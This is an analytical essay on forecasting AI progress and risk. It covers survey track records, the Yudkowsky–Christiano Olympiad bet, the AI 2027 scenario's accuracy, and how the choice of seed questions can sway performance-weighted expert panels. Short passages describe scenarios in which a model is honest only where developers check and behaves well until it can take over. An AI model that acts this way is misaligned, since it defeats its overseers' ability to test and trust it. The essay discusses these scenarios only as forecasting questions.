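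Forecasts also depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when the 2023 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. A year earlier, the median answer to the first version had been 2060.

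Their estimates of danger were steadier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would be extremely bad for humanity. In 2023 the medians on similar questions were 5% or 10%, and researchers who had barely thought about the subject also gave 5%. Respondents may have held a considered view through several surprises, or 5% may be the number people choose when they think something is unlikely but serious. AI Impacts defends the surveys as evidence of what researchers believe, but sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

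### The mathematics forecast

The researchers' worst forecasts were about mathematics. In 2016 their median date for AI proving theorems good enough for a top journal was 2066. By 2022 it had moved to 2037. In the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes, the median date for solving a famous open problem was about 2054.

AI reached that point in less than two years. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists results obtained with substantial help from AI, including the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to many more open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought one result, known as Quasi-Riemann,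 was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find that two of the solutions, to seemingly unrelated problems, used a technique he had developed.

Computer scientists had treated this milestone as important long before AI reached it, which weakens the objection that it is unfair to pick the researchers' worst miss after the fact. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic.

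The forecast reflects badly on practitioners in general, but a few may have seen the progress coming. LEAP's experts were less pessimistic in mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%. Todd, who gave 7% for the end of 2027, had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. That was a sensible guess about where the systems would fail, and many people who build them would probably have agreed.

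### Differences between occupations

In LEAP's comparisons between occupations, the forecasts of people who build AI systems mostly didn't differ from other experts', which suggests that building these systems doesn't give people a distinctive view of the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

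Small differences could still have gone undetected. If the averages of two groups of 76 really differed by 0.3 standard deviations, an ordinary test would detect the difference less than half the time. The categories are also a poor guide to who has practical experience. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 41 of the 76 computer scientists are professors, some of whom may never have trained a large model.

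These comparisons cover what the groups predicted, not how accurate they were. Analysts rarely score researchers and engineers separately. AI Impacts surveys people who have published papers, which leaves out many engineers, and Epoch's analysis of the AI Digest survey has no separate scores for the more experienced respondents. So the claim that engineers notice changes before outsiders is plausible but largely untested.

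### Seeds that would favour each group

Trend extrapolators should do best on quantities that someone measures repeatedly in the same way and will measure again within a few months. Examples are METR's time horizons, the computing power used to train new models, and company revenue with an up-to-date baseline. A benchmark makes a better seed when its leading score is between about 20% and 70% than when it is near the ceiling. On such questions an extrapolator can give narrow ranges and still be well calibrated, so she gains on both parts of the classical model's score. But a break in the trend during the study could ruin her score on most of the seeds at once.

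Seed questions about dated milestones, like those in the AI Impacts surveys, would probably count against practitioners, at least on the evidence since 2022, and they are slow to resolve. Seed questions about public opinion would favour neither group, as far as anyone can tell.

Some LEAP questions would make particularly strange seed questions. According to an early summary of the panel, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording, because the question had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert could do well on this question by knowing her colleagues' opinions, even if those opinions were wrong.

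Practitioners should have the advantage where there is no long data series to extend. Organisers could ask whether a training method that works on a small model will also work on one ten times the size, which kinds of task the next model will fail, or how far its score will fall when testers replace familiar problems with new ones. Unpublished test results from AI developers could supply the answers. But those developers' employees might already know them, and a seed question can't measure judgement if the expert has seen the answer. The organisers would have to exclude each developer's staff from questions about its own models, which are the models they have the most practical knowledge of.

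## Risk theorists who expect abrupt change

Risk theorists who expect abrupt change could object that none of those seed questions tests their view. They expect the change only after AI passes some threshold, and their predictions for the period before it are much like everyone else's, so they don't count a record of smooth progress as evidence against them.

### What might change abruptly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, expects little visible build-up before AI becomes dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, described their attempt to find a disagreement they could test. In a comment, Yudkowsky named outcomes he thought would be more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends and somebody spending $10 trillion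 on training a single model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how AI could gradually speed up AI research. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and AI mainly helps researchers with the algorithms. To double the overall pace while compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speed-up needed is fourfold to ninefold, or about tenfold once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Repeated from model to model, such speed-ups could make progress extremely fast without any single large step.

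Control could also fail suddenly while capability rises smoothly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which developers have trained a model to be honest but can't tell whether it is committed to honesty, is honest because that currently serves some other goal, or is honest only about things they can check. The model would produce the same good test results in each case, and the developers wonder whether its honesty will "fall apart in some future situation".

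A record of smooth progress counts against some versions of these views. A theorist who gives a jump a 10% chance each year should give five years without one a 59% chance. Someone who thinks jumps are impossible gives the same five years a 100% chance, so that record shifts the odds by 1.7 to 1 against the theorist. It fails to count against her only if she puts the threshold for a jump at a level of capability that AI hasn't reached.

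The record of AI progress isn't entirely smooth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models. But people who agree that a series has accelerated can still disagree about why. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This could reflect a feedback loop, but OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

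### When rival theories give the same answers

An analyst who wants to compare two theories can start with the odds she gave them beforehand and update on the seeds:

new odds = old odds × P(seed answers | theory A) / P(seed answers | theory B).

If the probability of every possible set of answers is the same under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. More seeds of the same kind don't help.

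Theories of self-accelerating research predict a different path from steady growth early on, but the difference may be too small to measure. Suppose one expert expects the length of task AI can complete to double every six months. Another also expects the next doubling to take six months, but expects each one after it to take 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Growth if the doubling time is constant | Growth if each doubling takes 10% less time |
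| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 29-fold |
| 3 years | 64-fold | about 420-fold |
| 4 years | 256-fold | about 40,000-fold |

A seed question that resolves within six months can't distinguish between these experts. After a year their forecasts differ by about 9%. If such forecasts are typically off by 30%, an analyst would need more than fifty independent one-year seed questions before she could expect odds of ten to one in favour of the right theory. After four years a single question would be enough to tell which theory is right, but by then AI would have changed enormously if the second expert was right.

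The classical model can still give these two experts very different weights, even though the seeds contain no information about which theory is right. Suppose both experts are well calibrated and give equally concentrated ranges, but by luck two of ten true values fall outside one expert's 90% ranges and four of ten fall outside the other's. With splits of 1-4-4-1 and 2-3-3-2, they score 0.83 and 0.10, so the luckier expert gets 89% of the weight. If the steady-growth expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and her colleague puts it at 30%, the pooled estimate is about 4% when she is the luckier one and about 27% when her colleague is.

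### The price of a wide range

Discontinuity theorists may also lose influence because they are less certain. If two experts have equal statistical accuracy but information scores of 2.0 and 0.5, they get 80% and 20% of the weight. On a background scale from 0 to 100, an expert scores about 2.0 with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 46, 50 and 54, and about 0.5 with quantiles of 29, 50 and 71, which make the 90% range about five times as wide.

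That is fair if she was vague about something her colleague understood. It is harder to defend if she knew the trend equally well and widened her range to allow for a break. Suppose both experts expect a benchmark score of about 50, and the extrapolator gives quantiles of 42, 50 and 58. The theorist assigns a 90% chance to the same forecast and a 10% chance to a jump to between 60 and 100, so her quantiles are 42, 51 and 80. Her information score is 0.75 and the extrapolator's is 1.34, so if they are equally accurate, she gets 36% of the weight.

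If she thought a jump had only a 3% chance, her score would suffer much less. Her 95% quantile would still fall within the ordinary forecast, at about 60, and her answers would look almost the same as the extrapolator's. Three quantiles can't record a belief in an event with a 3% chance, even if the panel was convened to assess that event.

The theorist would gain weight if the jump happened during the study, but her accuracy score would still be very low. A jump that lifted all ten benchmarks at once would put every true value above the extrapolator's range and about half of them above hers. She would score about 0.00002 and the extrapolator less than a billionth, so she would get nearly all the weight. But both would fail by the classical model's usual standards, because the seeds weren't independent.

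### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement that would resolve soon. In late 2021 they forecast whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and gave it 8%. Yudkowsky spent less time on it and said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal results in July 2025. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's statements had left unclear whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year, but a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano agreed. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours him by two to one. If the two started with equal weight, Yudkowsky would now have 67% and Christiano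 33%. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1 (0.92/0.84).

A two-to-one ratio is weak evidence even about who forecasts AI better. Yudkowsky also thought the result unlikely. Christiano first wrote that observers should double Yudkowsky's relative weight. He then moved this to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

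The result is even weaker evidence about whether change will be abrupt. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. But he also said that the bet hardly tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Nor, he said, did it do much to test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated theorem proving.

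People could also give a high forecast without expecting abrupt change. One commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would give a forecast above 16%, and another gave 30%. Someone else reported betting the play-money market down from 58% to 40%. All of them would gain more credit than Yudkowsky. The XPT's domain experts, at 8.6%, were close to Christiano. The question mostly separated people by how quickly they expected AI to improve at mathematics.

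### How the *AI 2027* team has done

The team behind *AI 2027* has a longer scored record. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff entered forecasts in the AI Digest survey under their own names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen and Kokotajlo are two of the scenario's five authors, but Vollmer isn't one of them. Among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, Kokotajlo came 8th.

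If ranks were pure luck, three people picked in advance would all finish in the top tenth about once in a thousand tries. Three colleagues who share a view of AI are not independent, so the result is less impressive than those odds suggest, but it is still good. One reservation is that Eli Lifland, another author, resolved the questions and chose the scoring method. He kept his own forecasts anonymous for that reason.

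Compared with other respondents, the three did best on Cybench, which most people had underestimated, and on public concern about AI, which most had overestimated. They did worst on software and machine-learning tasks, where they expected too much progress. High forecasts alone therefore don't explain their ranks. But respondents with short timelines generally did no better in the survey, so the ranks are better evidence about these three people than about everyone who shares their views.

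The scenario describes rapid feedback in which AI takes over coding, then the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. Capability doesn't have to jump overnight at any point. The classical model couldn't score the scenario, because it isn't a probability forecast. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means that events should usually move more slowly than it describes.

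| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The 2026 revenue figures come from Todd, who considers the AI 2027 scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90% in August.

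These percentages depend on how the authors graded their own work. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, because seven of them were about compute. The time-horizon forecast is harder to grade. The AI Futures Project found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from its 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line it had published, which contained an error. A scorer would normally use the published forecast.

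### The speed-up at Anthropic

The closest thing to a direct test of self-accelerating research came in autumn 2026, when METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

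Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the 2025 scenario reached about five months later. The finding surprised them. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The 2025 scenario was more accurate here than their latest forecasts, so scores on this question would depend on which of the two the organisers used.

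The finding counts as a successful prediction for people who expected research to accelerate, but it doesn't settle whether capability jumps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Outside panellists would have had only the public series, and they still can't check most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

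### Making the view testable

Critics of the discontinuity view can appeal to Cooke's requirement of empirical control. If a theorist's view is compatible with any result before the threshold, those results can't test it, and if such theorists earned weight anyway, anyone could earn it by predicting an untestable disaster. Defenders reply that seed questions drawn from a calm period test only whether people can forecast calm periods. An untested theory hasn't earned any weight, but an extrapolator who gave the same answers to the seed questions hasn't earned more weight than the theorist. Giving the theorist zero weight would treat the lack of a test result as a bad result.

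A theorist who expects abrupt change can help by saying which results would count against her. Lifland and colleagues have done this. They all think AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, by enough that a company would rather lose its whole human research staff than its AI. If one expert gives this a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, the result would favour the first expert by six to one if AI reaches that point in 2027, and the sceptic by 2.25 to one if it doesn't. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately causes a substantial slowdown, so organisers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as one.

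Repeating METR's study would provide earlier evidence. Cotra's argument implies that progress should keep speeding up as AI does more of the research. If staff get far more help from AI a year later but progress is still only twice the old rate, something, such as a shortage of experimental compute, is probably holding it back, and the feedback is weaker than she feared.

Organisers could also ask experts in advance which results would change their minds. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI had outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. A seed question about such projects would therefore bear on most of their disagreement about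 acceleration, but one about the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would not, because many of them already expected AI to do very well on it. The two groups still disagreed about extreme social consequences even when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

Predictions that control will fail suddenly are harder to test in advance. A theorist who thinks models have learned to be honest only where developers check can predict that models will deceive people more often on matters developers seldom check, and researchers can test this. But if she thinks a model will behave perfectly until it can take over, no earlier test of its behaviour can count for or against her view.

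Yudkowsky's view makes some outcomes unlikely, such as several years of very rapid economic growth before any catastrophe, and seeing them would count against him. Christiano was willing to bet on growth but struggled to write fair terms. Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and Christiano was unsatisfied with a bet he wouldn't have to pay until just before the world ended.

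## How the choice of seed questions can decide who wins

Yudkowsky and Christiano both had to accept the terms of a bet before it could count. Experts on a performance-weighted panel rarely have a veto over the seed questions, because the organisers usually choose them. Organisers can change the result by choosing different questions, even if they keep the same scoring formula.

### Two tests of the same two experts

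Suppose a panel consists of a trend extrapolator, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and a generalist forecaster, who puts it at 0.5%. Their information scores are equal, so only statistical accuracy affects their weights. The organisers could use ten seed questions about AI capability, such as benchmark scores, or ten about social impact, such as employment and public opinion. The extrapolator judges capability well but expects society to change faster than it does, while the generalist judges social change well but underestimates AI capability.

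The splits in the table count the true values in each of an expert's four ranges, from lowest to highest.

| Seeds | Extrapolator's split and accuracy | Generalist's split and accuracy | Weights | Pooled risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten on capability | 0-5-5-0, 0.55 | 0-2-4-4, 0.006 | 99% and 1% | 4.95% |
| Ten on social impact | 4-4-2-0, 0.006 | 0-5-5-0, 0.55 | 1% and 99% | 0.55% |
| All twenty | 4-9-7-0, 0.056 | 0-7-9-4, 0.056 | 50% each | 2.75% |

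The pooled risk is nine times as high with the capability seeds as with the social-impact seeds, although neither expert has changed an answer. Both sets are reasonable tests, and together they correctly show that the extrapolator knows more about capability and the generalist knows more about social impact.

The scores come from the chi-square formula, which Hanea and Nane warn is a poor approximation with only ten seeds. Calculating them from the exact probabilities of every possible split raises the stronger expert's score from 0.55 to 0.74 and leaves the weaker expert's at about 0.006, so the weights stay at roughly 99% and 1%.

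Pooling two single probabilities simplifies the method. A real panel would average the experts' whole distributions for a quantity, such as deaths in a given decade. But with weights this uneven, that average would also nearly match one expert's distribution.

When all twenty seed questions are used, two experts who each looked well calibrated on their own subject barely clear the conventional threshold of 0.05. The pooled risk is then exactly what equal weighting would have given, and equal weighting needs no seed questions.

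### How seeds come to favour a camp

The most obvious way seed questions can favor some experts is by topic. A panel that needs seed questions might well borrow them from the AI Digest survey, though the survey was not meant for weighting experts. Epoch AI describes it as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research sets off a surge in capability. About half the survey's questions are therefore about benchmarks related to AI research, where the respondents' median forecasts were mostly good.

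Adding questions about real-world effects wouldn't necessarily make the list neutral. The same respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. An organiser who has chosen "social impact" as the topic can still favour the bold forecasters by asking about revenue, or the cautious ones by asking about opinion polls.

The period matters too, because answers from one year often share a cause. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a panel for a property investment firm whose sixteen seeds were quarterly office rents in four Dutch cities. Only four of the sixteen answers were above the median of the equally weighted pool. One weak year in the office market could explain this, and it would reward experts who happened to be pessimistic. Seeds from a year of disappointing AI releases would favour cautious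 forecasters in the same way.

Organisers have less freedom over the time horizon of seed questions, because they need answers during the study or soon after it. Most seeds will therefore resolve within months. This favours forecasters whose errors take longer to appear, as the errors of LEAP's experts did on FrontierMath.

Some indicators hardly move during a study. On the AI Digest question about public concern, a forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median forecast. If a seed list is full of indicators like this, an expert can centre narrow ranges on today's values and score well on both accuracy and information. An expert with good reasons to expect little change would get the same weight as someone who never expects any, and a theorist who widens her ranges to allow for a sudden change would get less.

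A good score on such questions can mean very little. In one of the Delft panels, experts forecast each morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange after seeing the previous day's close. They scored very well, according to Cooke and Goossens, but could not beat a forecast based on the historical average.

### Where the cut-off falls

The cut-off can turn a small difference on the seed questions into a large difference in influence. *Cooke's Classical Model*, a Delft bachelor's thesis (de Nooy, 2025), lists three common ways to set it. Analysts can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, set the cut-off low enough to keep every expert, or choose the value that gives the pool its best score.

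Suppose that in the twenty-seed example one more true value had fallen just below the extrapolator's 5% quantile instead of just above it. Her split would be 5-8-7-0, and her accuracy would drop from 0.056 to 0.014. If the analyst keeps everyone, or uses a threshold of 0.01, the extrapolator has 20% of the weight and the pooled risk is 1.4%. With a threshold of 0.05 she has no weight, so the one changed seed result and the choice of threshold together lower the pooled risk from 2.75% to 0.5%.

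The optimised cut-off can be just as sensitive. On the property panel, the most accurate of the five experts received all the weight. A pool of the first and third most accurate would have scored better, but a cut-off can't admit the third expert while leaving out the second. When Cooke and Goossens removed the seeds one at a time, eight of the sixteen removals changed the pool substantially. They explain that removing some seeds pushed the second expert's accuracy below the third's, which let the third expert in.

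In those eight cases the pool's statistical accuracy stayed between 0.29 and 0.36, close to the original 0.33, but its distribution moved about as far as the experts typically differed from one another. Someone checking only the scores would have thought the result was stable.

### Rigging and honest mistakes

An organiser who wanted a particular answer could choose seed questions that favour it. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten seeds from the twenty in the example, and they give pooled risks from about 0.5% to about 5%. If she has already seen the experts' answers, she can search for a selection that gives the result she wants. Even if she hasn't, she could guess that benchmark questions will help one panellist and opinion polls another, because most people who work on AI risk have published their views.

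Cooke and Goossens write that it is "impossible to tweak" the performance scores "for extra-scientific expediency." That is a fair description of the formula once the seed questions, the answers and the analyst's settings are fixed, but it doesn't cover the choice of which seed questions to ask.

Some types of seed question are easier to rig than others. Hanea and Nane rank predictions about the panel's own subject as the most desirable seeds, and questions about past events in a neighbouring subject as a last resort. An organiser who uses questions about the past can look up the answers before choosing which questions to include. Using predictions prevents this, though she still chooses the topics.

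Honest organisers can produce the same bias without noticing. The easiest source of seeds for an AI panel is the questions already on forecasting sites. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected 265 of these about AI, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, and sorted them by topic. About 72% concerned AI capability or investment, and 10% concerned harm caused by AI. An organiser who drew twenty at random would get about fourteen on capability or investment and two on harm, which would give an advantage to people who are good at forecasting capability.

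A seed question can also look relevant but test very little. For a panel on space debris, the target questions were about the flow of debris over the next ten years, and the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures, so they assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count this as a failed choice of seeds. It would have been hard to foresee from any rulebook, and Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, note that there is little prescriptive guidance on what makes a good test question, beyond fairly obvious advice such as avoiding ones that are easy to guess.

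If the organisers make an honest mistake in choosing seed questions, an expert who loses her weight as a result can't accuse them of bad faith, but she can say that the test didn't measure what they claimed. Outsiders usually can't tell from the published weights whether a mistake or rigging was responsible, so safeguards need to deal with both.

It helps to know who chose the seeds and what they stood to gain. An AI developer that wants light regulation would benefit from a low estimate, and could suggest social indicators that have changed slowly. A campaign group that wants strict regulation could suggest fast-rising benchmarks. A forecasting organisation might want its own forecasters to get the weight, and would know from past tournaments what they are good at. Clients also have an interest, and those that commissioned the 45 Delft panels reviewed and approved the results.

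Sometimes the interested party controls the answer rather than the question. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were at persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, which left the question without an answer. OpenAI may have had good reasons unrelated to forecasters. But if a panel on regulating OpenAI had used this as one of its ten seed questions, the company would have removed it partway through the test.

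### Asking experts which questions matter

Organisers could try to avoid this by starting from the target and working backwards to the questions that bear on it. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute did roughly that in their conditional-trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

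The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight highly skilled generalist forecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each. After this round and some other filtering had shortened the list, they spent around 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, most of them also judged popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

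The study measures how much an answer would be expected to change a person's mind. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at u and the chance of some event at q, and her risk estimate would become u₁ if the event happened and u₀ if it didn't. The value of the question is

q·D(u₁, u) + (1 − q)·D(u₀, u), where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Dividing this by its largest possible value, −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u), gives the share of her uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove.

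One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If it didn't happen, the risk would fall to about 0.05%. Under the formula, these numbers mean the forecaster expected the answer to remove 25% of the uncertainty.

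Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular questions.

The result is encouraging, but the comparison favors the interview questions. The forecasters who judged the final questions had also helped to pick them from the original 75, whereas the popular questions came from sites that don't select for informativeness. The sample is also small. The forecaster in the example accounts for most of the top 2030 question's average score of 3.55%, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5% on it. Leaving out that one answer would lower the average for all the interview questions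 resolving by 2030 from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which is still well above the average for the popular ones.

The study also records how people expect to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they do until the events happen or don't. Several forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability. McCaslin and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the scores of particular questions.

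A question can be informative about extinction and still make a poor seed. For example, the forecaster who valued the 25% question most was almost sure that the event wouldn't happen. If it doesn't, everyone who gave it a low probability gets nearly full marks, whatever they think about extinction. The interview method is therefore better at finding topics than at supplying finished seeds. An organiser could take a topic from it, such as AI systems denying people services, and look for a related quantity that changes every few months.

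### What each camp finds telling

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk was about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the generalists. The two groups gave similar rankings to some of the thirteen questions they both rated, but differed sharply on others. The table gives each question's rank and the average factor by which a "yes" would change the group's estimate of extinction risk.

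| Question | Sceptical forecasters | Concerned experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, do specialists think that a pathogen able to cause extinction will be feasible and cheap to make? | 4th, × 1.9 | 12th, × 0.8 |
| By 2030, does AI buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own? | 13th, × 1.0 | 7th, × 1.6 |
| Does AI match human intelligence before 2040? | 12th, × 1.0 | 3rd, × 1.4 |
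| By 2070, is there still no highly general AI that passes tests of alignment? | 7th, × 0.8 | 1st, × 1.5 |

On the pathogen and alignment questions, the groups disagreed about which answer would be bad news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the sceptics took the absence of an aligned general AI to mean there would be no general AI at all. The concerned experts presumably pictured a powerful AI that nobody had managed to align. Only four to six experts rated each question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, so the exact ranks could easily change in a larger study.

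The groups also differed on timing, and the evidence for this difference is a little stronger. The concerned experts expected the average question resolving by 2030 to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty, and the average later question to remove 5.9% (p = 0.043). For the sceptics the figures were 1.2% and 1.5%. Requiring seeds to resolve soon is a practical necessity, but it isn't neutral between the groups. It would exclude most of what the concerned experts consider good evidence, while the sceptics would lose very little because they expect earlier questions to be almost as informative as later ones.

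### Do the safeguards work?

Fixing the seeds and the cut-off in advance is the easiest protection. Hemming and colleagues report that users of the classical model usually agree beforehand to adopt whichever pool scores best. An AI panel could go further and lodge the whole plan with an outside body before anyone answers. The plan would list the questions, the source for each answer, the cut-off rule, and what happens if a company drops a category or a benchmark changes. This would stop an organiser from searching through those 184,756 combinations after seeing the scores, but not from choosing capability questions at the start because she knows who is good at them.

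Outside reviewers might catch that. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the field check that the questions are a fair test. On a disputed subject, it would make sense to choose reviewers who disagree about the target, because two who both favor benchmarks could approve ten questions about benchmarks in good faith.

Organisers could also let each camp nominate an equal number of seeds. No published panel on AI risk seems to have tried this, but the conditional-trees study has one piece of evidence for it. Its organisers asked five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to guess which questions those experts would find informative. For questions resolving by 2030, the guesses correlated negatively with the experts' own ratings. One question the colleagues had put in the bottom half came second among the experts' 2030 questions. So organisers who choose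 seeds on a camp's behalf may badly misjudge which questions that camp finds informative.

The nominators would have to stay off the panel. Hanea and Nane say specialists who help write the seeds can't also answer them, because they have had time to think about the questions and may know the answers. In a field as small as AI risk, that could exclude some of the best panellists. A researcher who belongs to no camp would also have nobody to nominate questions for her.

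If each camp nominates questions it expects to answer well, everyone will probably get mediocre scores and roughly equal weights, as in the last row of the first table. The weights would differ more if one camp did well on the other's questions. Suppose the extrapolator had scored 0-5-5-0 on the social-impact seeds as well. Her accuracy over all twenty seeds would be 0.24, against the generalist's 0.056. She would get 81% of the weight, and the pooled risk would be about 4.1%. This result would be fairly persuasive because the generalist's camp had chosen half of the questions.

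Grouping the seeds into topic blocks has much the same effect, and nobody has to declare a camp. Hanea and Nane advise a balanced selection when a panel covers several disciplines, but add that the boundaries are often blurry. The number of seeds on each topic matters a great deal. Suppose the organisers use all ten capability seeds but only five on social impact, on which the extrapolator scores 2-2-1-0 and the generalist 0-3-2-0. Over the fifteen seeds their accuracy scores are 0.39 and 0.03, so the extrapolator gets 93% of the weight and the pooled risk is 4.7%, even though the organisers could truthfully say that a third of the seeds were about social impact.

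Equal numbers of benchmark and social-impact seed questions can also mislead. Ten questions about benchmark scores that all rise when the same new model is released provide less independent information than ten social-impact questions spread over jobs, elections, crime and public opinion.

Analysts can also recalculate the result with each seed removed in turn, a standard check in the classical model, but this can be falsely reassuring. In the invented example, if only the ten capability seeds are used, removing any one of them leaves the pooled risk at 4.7% or higher, so the estimate looks solid. Removing a whole block from the full set of twenty changes the pooled risk from 2.75% to either 4.95% or 0.55%. Removing blocks is therefore the more useful test, though analysts still can't use it to learn how a topic that nobody included would have changed the result.

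de Nooy removed each question in turn from 49 panels and recalculated the pool's accuracy score. For the ordinary performance-weighted pool, having more questions brought no clear gain in stability. For the version that recalculates weights for each question, scores became steadier from about 17 questions. The thesis follows accuracy scores rather than estimates of the target, and on the property panel it was the estimates that moved.

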